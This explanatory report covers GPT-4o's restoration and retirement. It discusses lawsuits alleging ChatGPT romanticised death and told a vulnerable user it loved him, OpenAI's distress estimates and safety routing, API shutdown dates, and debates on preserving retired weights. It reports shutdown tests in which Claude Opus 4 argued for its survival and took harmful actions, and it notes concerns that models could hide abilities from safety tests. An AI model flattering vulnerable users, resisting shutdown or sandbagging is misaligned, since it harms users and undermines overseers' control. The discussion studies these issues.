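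On 28 August Gordon asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine and said Raine's conversations resembled his own. ChatGPT agreed that such intimacy could be dangerous but insisted that their relationship was different. On 8 October he began a conversation that ran to 289 pages, in which Gray alleges ChatGPT romanticised death and persuaded her son that it would be a relief. A Futurism reporter read the whole exchange and found that ChatGPT had mentioned the suicide hotline only once. OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the complaint, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

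If the transcripts are accurate and complete, they are strong evidence of how GPT-4o treated one vulnerable man after its return. They also connect his case to the restoration more directly than any other case, because ChatGPT treated the model's return as a reunion. They can't show what would have happened if the model had not come back. Gordon had struggled with his mental health for some time and was seeing both a therapist and a psychiatrist. He might have given up on ChatGPT, or he might have had similar conversations with GPT-5. GPT-4o may not even have written every answer in October, since OpenAI had begun sending some sensitive conversations to other models in September. The company's records should show which model wrote each answer.

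OpenAI knew more about GPT-4o's risks when it restored the model than when it first launched it, which may matter to a court. Three days before the first removal, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion. On 10 August, as the model was returning, Altman wrote that if a user was "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", the company did not want its AI to reinforce that, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. He added that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction. The Raines filed their suit sixteen days later. Although OpenAI can't claim that the danger was unknown when it brought GPT-4o back, the restoration probably exposed far fewer people to the model than the original deployment had.

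### OpenAI's estimates of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble. Platformer multiplied those percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
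| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI derived these figures from what people wrote to ChatGPT, so they count signs in conversations, not diagnoses. Counts of rare events are also sensitive to mistakes. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand as psychotic or manic, that would add up to 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate. OpenAI may have checked for such errors, but the percentages shouldn't be read as precise. They could also be too low, because some people in a crisis never mention it.

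The estimates don't establish cause. Someone who expresses suicidal intent may have felt it long before opening the app, and may use ChatGPT because they have nobody else to tell. The estimates also cover all of ChatGPT at a time when GPT-5 was the default, so they can't show whether the people who still chose GPT-4o were in more trouble than other users.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, compares two versions of GPT-5, not GPT-5 with GPT-4o. One is the default model of 15 August, and the other is an update that OpenAI released on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. A language model graded each answer, and the score is the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's rules.

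| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, expressed intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August model therefore gave an unacceptable answer in nearly three-quarters of the mental health tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so this is not an estimate of the rate in real conversations about mental health. The choice of cases also exaggerates the improvement, since a model tested on cases it already handles badly has little room to do worse. The baseline also differed slightly from the GPT-5 that users first met. It is probably the version that OpenAI made "warmer and friendlier" after the backlash, which Tangermann describes and which came out that same week.

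The addendum shows that if OpenAI had refused to bring GPT-4o back in August, its users would have moved to a model with serious weaknesses of its own in these conversations. After 3 October the alternative was considerably better, so staying with GPT-4o carried a higher relative risk. Gordon's final conversation began on 8 October.

In August, OpenAI wrote in an account of its safeguards that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The October update of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises*. Both are OpenAI's own relative figures, but they agree in direction with Keeman and Keeman's finding that GPT-4o was worse at detecting a crisis. Together, these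 results make it likely that GPT-4o was the riskier model for someone in danger. However, none of these tests followed users to find out whether bad answers led to harm.

### Benefit, and harm from withdrawal

Many users credit GPT-4o with relieving loneliness, anxiety or depression, and a few with keeping them alive. There is no good reason to assume they are lying or that all of them are mistaken. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved somewhat whatever they used. Someone who enjoyed being agreed with may also report feeling better when their condition hasn't improved. A trial that randomly assigned lonely or depressed people to GPT-4o, another model or no chatbot could separate these effects.

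Public records are also more likely to document harm than benefit. A family that has lost someone may hire a lawyer, obtain the transcripts and attract reporters. A person who decided to live after talking to GPT-4o leaves no comparable record that others could check. The lawsuits therefore contain far more detailed evidence than the testimonials, but this doesn't mean harm was more common than help.

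The evidence of harm from withdrawal is better, though the harm is milder. Do and colleagues found a rise in distressed language after changes to AI companions, using unrelated communities as a comparison. But their data ended 14 days after each change, so they can't distinguish short-term distress from lasting harm.

In the transcripts, Gordon told ChatGPT that he had "lost something" while GPT-4o was gone, and the lawyers suing OpenAI describe his relief when it came back. His distress was real, but his mother holds the restored model responsible for his death. Feeling better when GPT-4o returned is therefore poor evidence that the return was good for someone. Distress at a removal is also ambiguous, because people can suffer when they lose something, whether it was helping or harming them.

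### What would show whether six more months did harm

Counting deaths would probably not show whether bringing GPT-4o back added to the harm. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If the 129,000 to 900,000 people who chose GPT-4o on an average day in January 2026 had been a fixed group with that average risk, about 6 to 41 of them would have died by suicide during the six months of restored access, even with no effect from the model. If GPT-4o had raised the risk by half, there would have been 3 to 21 additional deaths. Chance variation is about 2 deaths in the smaller group and 6 in the larger, so the increase would not be noticeable in the smaller group. It would be noticeable in the larger group only if somebody learned of every death, which OpenAI usually has no way to do.

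The signs of distress that OpenAI already tracks are much more common. If the smaller group matched the rate for ChatGPT as a whole, about 190 people in it would express suicidal intent in any given week, give or take about 14 by chance. A 50% increase would add 97 people, which would be detectable almost immediately. False alarms would matter less here than in the published estimates, as long as they affected both sides of a comparison equally.

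OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 for subscribers but not for free users, which makes it possible to study the effect of renewed access. The company could take people from both groups who had used GPT-4o in the same way before August and track their signs of distress over the next six months. If the subscribers' rate rose relative to the free users' rate, that would be evidence that renewed access did harm, and if it fell, that access helped. This would be fairer than comparing people who chose GPT-4o with people who did not, because those who chose it may have been lonelier or more unwell to begin with.

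This analysis should include every subscriber who had access, whether or not they switched GPT-4o back on, to avoid self-selection. It would still be flawed because paying customers differ from free ones, some free users subscribed to get the model back, and the rerouting of sensitive conversations from September would make GPT-4o look safer than it was. The model's removal on 13 February 2026 allows a second test. A brief rise in distress afterwards would suggest harm from losing the model, while a lasting fall below the earlier level would suggest that access had been harmful.

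OpenAI's October 2025 publications don't contain these comparisons, and only the company has the records needed to make them. The lawsuits may reveal some of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to retrieve terabytes of documents and electronic records from OpenAI and to question at least 20 of its staff. They also expect protective orders, which can keep such evidence confidential, so the court may learn how six more months of GPT-4o affected its users before the public does.

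## How was GPT-4o kept running after OpenAI had replaced it?

OpenAI kept GPT-4o running in two places after GPT-5 became the default. In the ChatGPT app, subscribers could choose it for six more months, although from September 2025 other models answered some of their messages. In the API, developers could keep calling older versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last text version in January 2027.

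### How routing worked

OpenAI announced the change to the app on 2 September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to answer, and OpenAI had found in tests that they followed its safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

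Subscribers noticed the switching in late September. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI had started testing it. He began his post by acknowledging the "strong reactions to 4o responses" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that the post also widened the trigger from acute distress to "sensitive and emotional topics".

When subscribers chose GPT-4o, OpenAI's software checked each message separately and sent those it classified as sensitive to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. GPT-4o answered the rest, including messages that followed a sensitive one. ChatGPT named the active model only when subscribers asked.

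On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, and now considered it as good as the slower GPT-5 Thinking at answering people in distress. From then on, GPT-5 Instant answered the sensitive messages that people wrote to GPT-4o, so they got a reply sooner.

### What routing could and could not correct

Routing let OpenAI make GPT-4o safer without retraining it or taking it away again. If someone wrote that they wanted to die, a model that handled such messages better could reply, and the person could then go back to GPT-4o for help with a short story.

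But routing worked only on messages that the software classified as sensitive, and a delusion can grow over months through messages that each look harmless. Routing probably didn't prevent ordinary flattery either. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea is not in distress, so GPT-4o would presumably have answered. Even when the software did catch a message, GPT-4o's earlier answers remained in the conversation, and GPT-4o answered the next message that seemed ordinary.

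Austin Gordon's last conversation with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot mentioned the suicide hotline only once, began after routing had started. This would be a serious failure whichever model wrote most of the answers. If it was GPT-4o, the software failed to redirect a great many messages about death. If it was GPT-5, switching to a newer model did not make the conversation safe.

### Why users called it a covert removal

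Subscribers could not turn routing off or easily tell when it was happening. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". In their view, OpenAI had kept GPT-4o in the menu but withdrawn it from the conversations where it mattered most to them.

Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, investigated what made ChatGPT switch models. Lex had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus and examined 48 exchanges with it, using technical data that recorded which model had answered. When Lex wrote "Distil that last reply for me", the selected model, GPT-5, replied. When Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", the reply came from a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not mentioned publicly. Lex concluded that affection and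 talk of a relationship triggered the switch, and that distress had little effect.

This is one user's account, with one persona, and Lex tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. Earlier messages in the conversation may also have affected the two requests differently. But the result fits Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" much better than it fits "acute distress", so Lex was probably right that OpenAI was switching many harmless messages.

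Even a good detector would often switch messages from people who were not in danger. Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from a person in real danger, and that the software catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would switch 90 correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so about 96% of the switches would be mistakes. For even half of the switches to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of ordinary messages. These rates are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones, but danger is rare enough that false alarms would outnumber correct switches under most plausible assumptions. OpenAI could reasonably decide that catching a suicidal message is worth giving other people some unwanted GPT-5 answers. Those answers went mostly to people who talked to GPT-4o about their feelings.

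Calling the routing "covert" is partly fair. OpenAI had disclosed the plan in the subtitle of its 2 September post, but it did not announce when the switching began or that the trigger had widened. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the model could change without the user noticing. Asking ChatGPT which model was active was unreliable because routing applied to single messages, so the model that answered the question might not have written the previous reply. A visible label on each switched answer would have removed most of the grounds for calling the routing covert. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safeguards, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

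"Removal" is accurate only for some subscribers. Someone who used GPT-4o to draft marketing copy may never have had a message switched to GPT-5, while someone who talked to a companion every evening may have received many of the companion's replies from it. Routing may have been worse for the second person than an open retirement, because they could not tell which replies came from the model they had chosen.

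### Did GPT-4o's manner pass to its successors?

While restricting GPT-4o, OpenAI also made its newer models more like it in tone. According to Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are meant to replicate and improve on GPT-4o's warmer personality. The Hans India's *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new tone settings in similar terms. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, a change to these settings applied at once to all of a user's conversations. OpenAI also kept adjusting how the models responded by default.

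| Date | Model | Change, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | GPT-5 | "warmer and friendlier" |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better at recognising distress, in language that still feels supportive |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | "more measured and grounded in tone" |
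| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |

OpenAI moved unevenly towards GPT-4o's manner. It made GPT-5.2 more conversational a week before it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and more measured three days before the retirement took effect. The March change to GPT-5.3 concerned teasers, which invite the user to keep talking. OpenAI's own staff had criticised the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for being too eager to prolong conversations, and a similar habit had now appeared in a much later model that nobody was campaigning to save.

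OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o's successors some of its warmth, but it is harder to say whether they also flatter users as GPT-4o did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models on warmer answers made them more likely to agree with false beliefs, while instructing them to be warm did less harm. OpenAI made the January change to GPT-5.2 by rewriting the system prompt, the less harmful method in that study, but it has not said how it trained GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to be warm. OpenAI could quickly test for flattery by running the sycophancy evaluation from the GPT-5 launch on the newer models, once with the default settings and once with warmth turned up.

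OpenAI also set limits that had not applied to GPT-4o. On 27 October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. ChatGPT's statements to Gordon in August about loving him would plainly break the new rule. OpenAI was trying to keep the friendly tone and drop the claims of love, rather than copy GPT-4o.

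Some users who had turned to GPT-5.1 as a substitute for GPT-4o lost that model too. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one user described GPT-5.1 as a "proven assistant behavior" that later models had not fully preserved. #Keep4o users had made the same complaint about GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 was one of the models OpenAI had offered in response.

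### The API's separate timetable

OpenAI's February 2026 retirement of GPT-4o covered only the app. For developers, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the following dates for models with GPT-4o in their names.

| Version | Notice | Shutdown | Days of notice | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the version from the app | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
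| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | gpt-5.6-sol |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | gpt-6-luna |
| gpt-4o-audio and gpt-4o-realtime, for speech | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | 184 | gpt-audio-1.5 and gpt-realtime-2.1 |
| gpt-4o-transcribe, which turns speech into text | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | 184 | gpt-live-transcribe or gpt-transcribe |

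By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024 snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns, so that shutdown probably happened on time. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) found the January date unchanged on 26 November.

OpenAI's shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 did not end all API access to GPT-4o. Some people believe it did, probably because in November 2025 VentureBeat reported OpenAI's notice about that model as the end of GPT-4o in the API. VentureBeat later published a correction saying that the notice covered only a text model for chat, but parts of the article still refer to GPT-4o's API shutdown. The article also gives the date as 16 February, one day earlier than OpenAI does.

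On 29 January 2026 OpenAI wrote that there were "no changes at this time" in the API. That was correct, because it had announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest two months earlier. But chatgpt-4o-latest was shut down only four days after GPT-4o left the app, so the version people knew from ChatGPT disappeared from both services within a week, except in organisations' custom GPTs.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and sets its own retirement dates for them. The day after the app retirement, a developer named Hardip Patel asked on Microsoft's support forum whether a notice he had received meant his product would stop working (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). According to the accepted answer, Azure would retire the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 for Standard deployments. Customers on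 other deployment types, including those who reserve capacity, had until 1 October 2026. The answer gives no date for the November 2024 snapshot.

A copy of Microsoft's *Model retirements* table gives the same March date for the May 2024 snapshot and shows that Microsoft planned to start upgrading those customers automatically on 9 March. The August 2024 snapshot therefore leaves Azure at least 105 days before it leaves OpenAI's API, so the earlier retirement could have surprised a developer who followed only OpenAI's dates.

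### Why developers get months of notice

Developers often pin a version, meaning their software always calls the same dated snapshot of a model. They do this because a new model can break a working product. The software may need answers in an exact format, or depend on a prompt that someone spent weeks adjusting for one model.

GPT-6 Luna, the replacement for the last GPT-4o snapshots, costs less per token, the word fragment by which OpenAI bills, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). But it reasons before it answers unless told otherwise, which can slow the answers, raise the total bill and break older code that relies on function calling, in which the model triggers actions in other software.

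OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three for specialised ones such as chat variants. For preview models it may give as little as two weeks. It says customers need the time to evaluate replacements, test their applications and finish switching. It reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons.

The notice for chatgpt-4o-latest met the three-month minimum, and the notice for the May 2024 snapshot met the six-month minimum. The notice for the last two text snapshots did not meet the six-month minimum. As Digital Matters pointed out, it lasted three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. On 30 October, a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI gave no reason. GPT-4o's sycophancy is unlikely to be the explanation, because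 the same notice covers GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

Even this shortened notice was six times as long as the 15 days that ChatGPT subscribers got in February. The difference makes commercial sense, since a broken model in the API can stop another company's product from working. It is harder to justify by who depends on the model, since some subscribers had also organised their work around GPT-4o.

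Developers also make some of the same complaints as the campaigners. In the *Deprecation notice* thread, one called OpenAI's stated aims of better reliability and simpler model choice "not a good enough reason" to withdraw models that people had spent a lot of time adjusting. Another threatened to move to the French company Mistral or to Chinese or open models. A separate thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum contains a request for OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement".

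Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day as the snapshot they are built on. Owners cannot simply repeat the training on a newer model, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and has brought forward the last date for new jobs from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters.

Some of the remaining use is probably accidental. A website owner may have installed a chatbot or writing assistant in 2024 and never changed its settings or learned which model it used. The tool could keep using GPT-4o until the shutdown.

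Developers already had a financial reason to move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. In November 2025, according to VentureBeat, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and GPT-5.1 cost $1.25, while output cost $10 per million tokens for both. The input price matters most in long conversations, because the software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. A 300-token reply to a 10,000-token conversation would have cost about 2.8 cents with GPT-4o and 1.6 cents with GPT-5.1.

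### Why the version users loved had no fixed snapshot

Wu found that OpenAI never released its planned dated snapshot of the late March 2025 version, so the newest version that developers could pin was the one from November 2024. OpenAI has not explained why, but two events soon after it announced the plan may have changed its mind. In mid-April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 in the API, giving developers a newer fixed model that OpenAI said became a favourite with them. In late April it released the sycophantic update, and Altman's public criticism of that update also covered the late March version. A dated snapshot would have committed OpenAI to at least six months' notice before withdrawing that version.

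The missing snapshot limited what campaigners could do. After 17 February 2026, someone with programming skills could still build a private chatbot on GPT-4o, but only on a version at least four months older than the one they remembered. That version might sound similar, but it lacked the changes made in January and March 2025. As far as is publicly known, it also ran without the app's safeguards, because OpenAI announced routing only for ChatGPT.

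The missing snapshot also makes the model's harms harder to study. Most of the lawsuits concern conversations in the app, and many of those took place after March 2025. Outside researchers can no longer test the version people were using then. An expert could test the November 2024 snapshot for a court, but OpenAI could fairly reply that it differs from the version those people used.

### How long the tail is

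If the January date holds, GPT-4o will have been available through the API for 335 days after it left ChatGPT and for 525 days after GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default. Those 525 days would be more than half of the 976 days since its release in May 2024.

GPT-4o will also outlast the original GPT-5. OpenAI retired both from the app on the same day, but it plans to shut down GPT-5's API snapshot on 11 December 2026, 34 days before it shuts down the last GPT-4o text snapshots. It notified developers of the GPT-5 shutdown in June, four months before it notified them about GPT-4o. The order suggests that OpenAI sets these dates by developers' needs and its own convenience, with little regard for a model's known faults.

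OpenAI kept the alias for the version that people campaigned to save available for 194 days after GPT-5's launch, compared with 525 days for the older snapshots. Developers who switched to OpenAI's recommended replacement, gpt-5.1-chat-latest, had to move again when OpenAI shut that down on 23 July 2026.

OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A large customer could therefore still be running GPT-4o after the January date, even though public access has ended.

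## Does preserving a retired model's weights keep its flaws in use?

A company that retires a model can store its weights, delete them, share them with chosen people or publish them. Once OpenAI has shut down the last GPT-4o text snapshots, almost nobody outside the company will encounter the model's sycophancy unless somebody runs the weights again. The risk of preserving the model therefore depends mainly on who could run it.

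### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the clearest promise about old weights three months after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every model Anthropic has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company from that date. Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step" that would let it bring past models back later.

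Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement. Staff ask about the model's development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcript with the weights. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, its answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral but included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a trial support page for such users.

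Anthropic gave four reasons for taking retirement seriously. Storing the weights deals with some of them much better than others.

| Anthropic's concern about retirement | What storing the weights does about it |
|---|---|
| Users lose a model they value | Nothing, until Anthropic lets them use it again |
| Researchers can no longer study the model | Helps Anthropic's own staff, but not outsiders |
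| Some models act to avoid being replaced | May help, if models learn of the promise and it changes what they do |
| Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally | Avoids deletion, which nobody could reverse |

The concern about models avoiding replacement comes from tests in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where the company was about to take it offline. The model's answers included arguments for its continued existence. It strongly favoured ethical means, but took harmful actions when a scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make such behaviour less likely.

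The company said it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. Each model has to stay loaded on its own processors even when few people are using it, and engineers have to keep its software working as the systems around it change.

This argument is weaker for a popular old model than for a neglected one, because more users share the fixed cost. As an invented example, suppose that keeping a model ready costs $1 million a year, before the cost of answering messages. That is $2,000 each for 500 researchers, but less than $8 each for 129,000 people, the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in January 2026. With that many users, OpenAI could hardly have claimed that GPT-4o's processors were idle.

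### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's whole retirement process. Anthropic warned developers on 30 June 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and retired the model on 5 January 2026, but kept it available. All paying users of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, can still choose it. Developers must apply for API access, which Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it would grant liberally.

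After Opus 3 expressed an interest, in an interview, in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, Anthropic also set up a newsletter and planned to post an essay by the model every week for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* (2026) remarked that philosophical caution was getting harder to distinguish from marketing.

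In its announcement, Anthropic names no flaws in Opus 3. It praises the model's honesty, emotional sensitivity and "uncanny understanding of user interests", and #Keep4o campaigners said similar things about GPT-4o. Anthropic also says Opus 3 was its most aligned model at its release in March 2024, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched the company's intentions. That compares Opus 3 only with the models before it. Someone choosing between Opus 3 and a current Claude model would need a comparison with later models, especially in conversations with people in distress. Anthropic may have tested this, but it gives no results in the announcement.

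Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the exception it made for Opus 3, and it had said in advance that it was not promising other models the same treatment. By early December 2026 it had retired seven more models from its API, including Opus 4, the one in the shutdown tests. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again at some point, but it has not given a date.

Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, much less than OpenAI's six-month standard. A company can preserve a retired model's weights and still give its customers little time to switch.

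### What other developers have said

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it will keep GPT-4o's weights. In its January 2026 announcement, quoted by The Decoder, the company explained the retirement as a way to "focus on improving the models most people use today", and its schedule for developers covers dates and replacements. OpenAI has probably kept the weights, since storage is cheap and it is defending lawsuits in which the model's behaviour is a central question. But it could delete them once it no longer has those reasons to keep them.

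Google does not appear to have published a promise about the weights of its retired models either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, said in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading developer trying to address the welfare of its models. Although he was not discussing weight storage, his remark makes it less likely that another developer had made a similar promise unnoticed.

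Elon Musk's company xAI has instead published the weights of old models. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) cites its release of Grok-1 in March 2024, under a licence that lets anyone use and sell the model. Grok-1's 314 billion weights take up about 628 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. This shows why Anthropic could say its promise would cost little, and why stored weights are worth guarding, since a thief needs to copy only one file.

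OpenAI has published weights too, but never those of a retired ChatGPT model. Altman wrote in early 2025 that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the top priority (reproduced by Willison). On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI released its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI presented the release as part of a tradition that included Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

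A company can support open weights in general without committing to open any particular model. In July 2026 a group of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website that urged the American government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that had not signed, which implies that OpenAI had. Anthropic had nonetheless promised to store its old models. OpenAI, though apparently a signatory, had promised nothing about GPT-4o.

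### Four ways to keep an old model

"Preservation" can mean four arrangements, which differ in who is exposed to the model's flaws and what the developer can still do about them.

| Arrangement | Who is exposed to the flaw | Can the developer correct the model? | Can it withdraw the model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Only staff who run the model | Yes | Yes, by deleting the file | Claude Sonnet 4 |
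| Access for researchers | People the developer has approved | Yes | Yes | Close to Opus 3 in the API |
| Continued public service | Everyone who can select the model | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Open weights | Anyone who runs the model, or uses a service that does | Only its own copy | No | Grok-1 |

Storing a retired model's weights preserves its flaws but does not expose users to them. A scientist who wants to know why GPT-4o endorsed people's delusions needs the faulty version, so correcting the model before storing it would spoil the evidence. A promise to preserve GPT-4o would also have to name the versions it covers, since OpenAI changed the model repeatedly under one name. Almost nobody wants the sycophantic update of 25 April 2025 back in service, but it may be the most useful version to study.

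Researchers could do most of this work without a copy of the weights. OpenAI could let approved teams send messages to the late March 2025 version through a private API. The teams could repeat the crisis tests on the version people used, or run the blind comparison that would show how much of GPT-4o's appeal depended on its tendency to agree with users. Studying the model's internal workings would require the weights, but researchers could use them on OpenAI's premises. If something went wrong, OpenAI could end access the same day.

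The risk would come from loose rules about who counts as a researcher. Anthropic invites anyone who would find Opus 3 valuable to apply for access, which is closer to a public service than to a research program. That may be reasonable for a model with no known serious fault. For GPT-4o, an application form would do little to keep out someone who wanted their companion back and was willing to call it research.

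Keeping a model available on the developer's own service exposes far more people to its flaws than releasing its weights does, but it leaves the developer in control. OpenAI could reroute sensitive messages away from GPT-4o and later withdraw the model because the weights were on its own servers. It could not have done either if the weights had been open.

### Should a company promise never to delete a model?

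Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise but wanted it to go further. He thinks the major old models should stay available, even if access is slow and expensive, and he pointed out that the promise would lapse if Anthropic failed. His main argument is that future models will learn from public text about how companies treated earlier ones, which he expects to affect how they behave towards people. On this view, a company should treat old models considerately even if it doubts that they have moral standing.

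Such text plausibly has some effect, but nobody knows how large it is. Developers could measure it by training one copy of a model on documents that describe preservation and another on documents that describe deletion, then testing both in the same shutdown scenarios.

Models' answers about their own retirement are hard to interpret. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, presents data in which older Claude models object strongly to their retirement and newer ones much less. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights might have contributed to this difference. But Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to answer calmly. Mowshowitz suspects this of Opus 4.7, whose answers about its welfare struck him as trained. Starlight thinks newer models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the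 company. The data fit all three explanations.

Starlight objects to taking models out of service, so storing their weights would not satisfy the objection. Satisfying it would require developers to keep every model running, including one like GPT-4o, and the essay's evidence about what models prefer is too uncertain to justify that. The demand also has to be weighed against the evidence of harm to people, which is stronger, though courts have not yet tested it.

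The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, agrees with much of Anthropic's reasoning. He considers the loss to research an uncontroversial concern and thinks the possible welfare of models deserves some precaution. He understands the commercial case for keeping models that users like, though he considers the attachment to GPT-4o misguided. But he rejects the idea of preserving weights so that models will not resist shutdown. He argues that if people have to choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built and deployed it.

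He is right that nobody should release a model known to blackmail people when threatened with replacement. But the behaviour has appeared in simulations, and developers can't be sure which models would repeat it outside them. A company can refuse to release models with this known fault and still store retired models' weights as a cheap precaution in case testing missed it in some of them. Keeping a dangerous model running for fear of its reaction would be appeasement, but storing its weights doesn't keep it running.

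Häggström's stronger objection is that the promise has no exceptions. He imagines a model that, months after its release, turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons or at improving itself. Criminals might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out of the company. He argues that Anthropic ought to delete the weights if the danger were severe enough, so it should not have promised to keep them.

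Better storage would address part of this concern. One reader of Häggström's essay suggested an offline facility where researchers could study the model until a fixed deletion date. An offline copy would be much harder to steal, though Anthropic has not described how it stores old weights. Deletion could also worsen another problem Häggström worries about, that capable models may hide their abilities during safety tests. A model that acts to avoid deletion has more reason to hide a dangerous ability if revealing it would lead to deletion. Still, some models could be too dangerous to store safely, and Anthropic could make an exception for them without weakening the rest of its promise much.

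GPT-4o is far from meeting that exception. Its alleged harm came through long conversations with vulnerable people, and a stored copy isn't talking to anyone. If thieves took the weights, the result would be much like an open release that OpenAI had not chosen. That would be bad, but not the kind of catastrophe Häggström has in mind.

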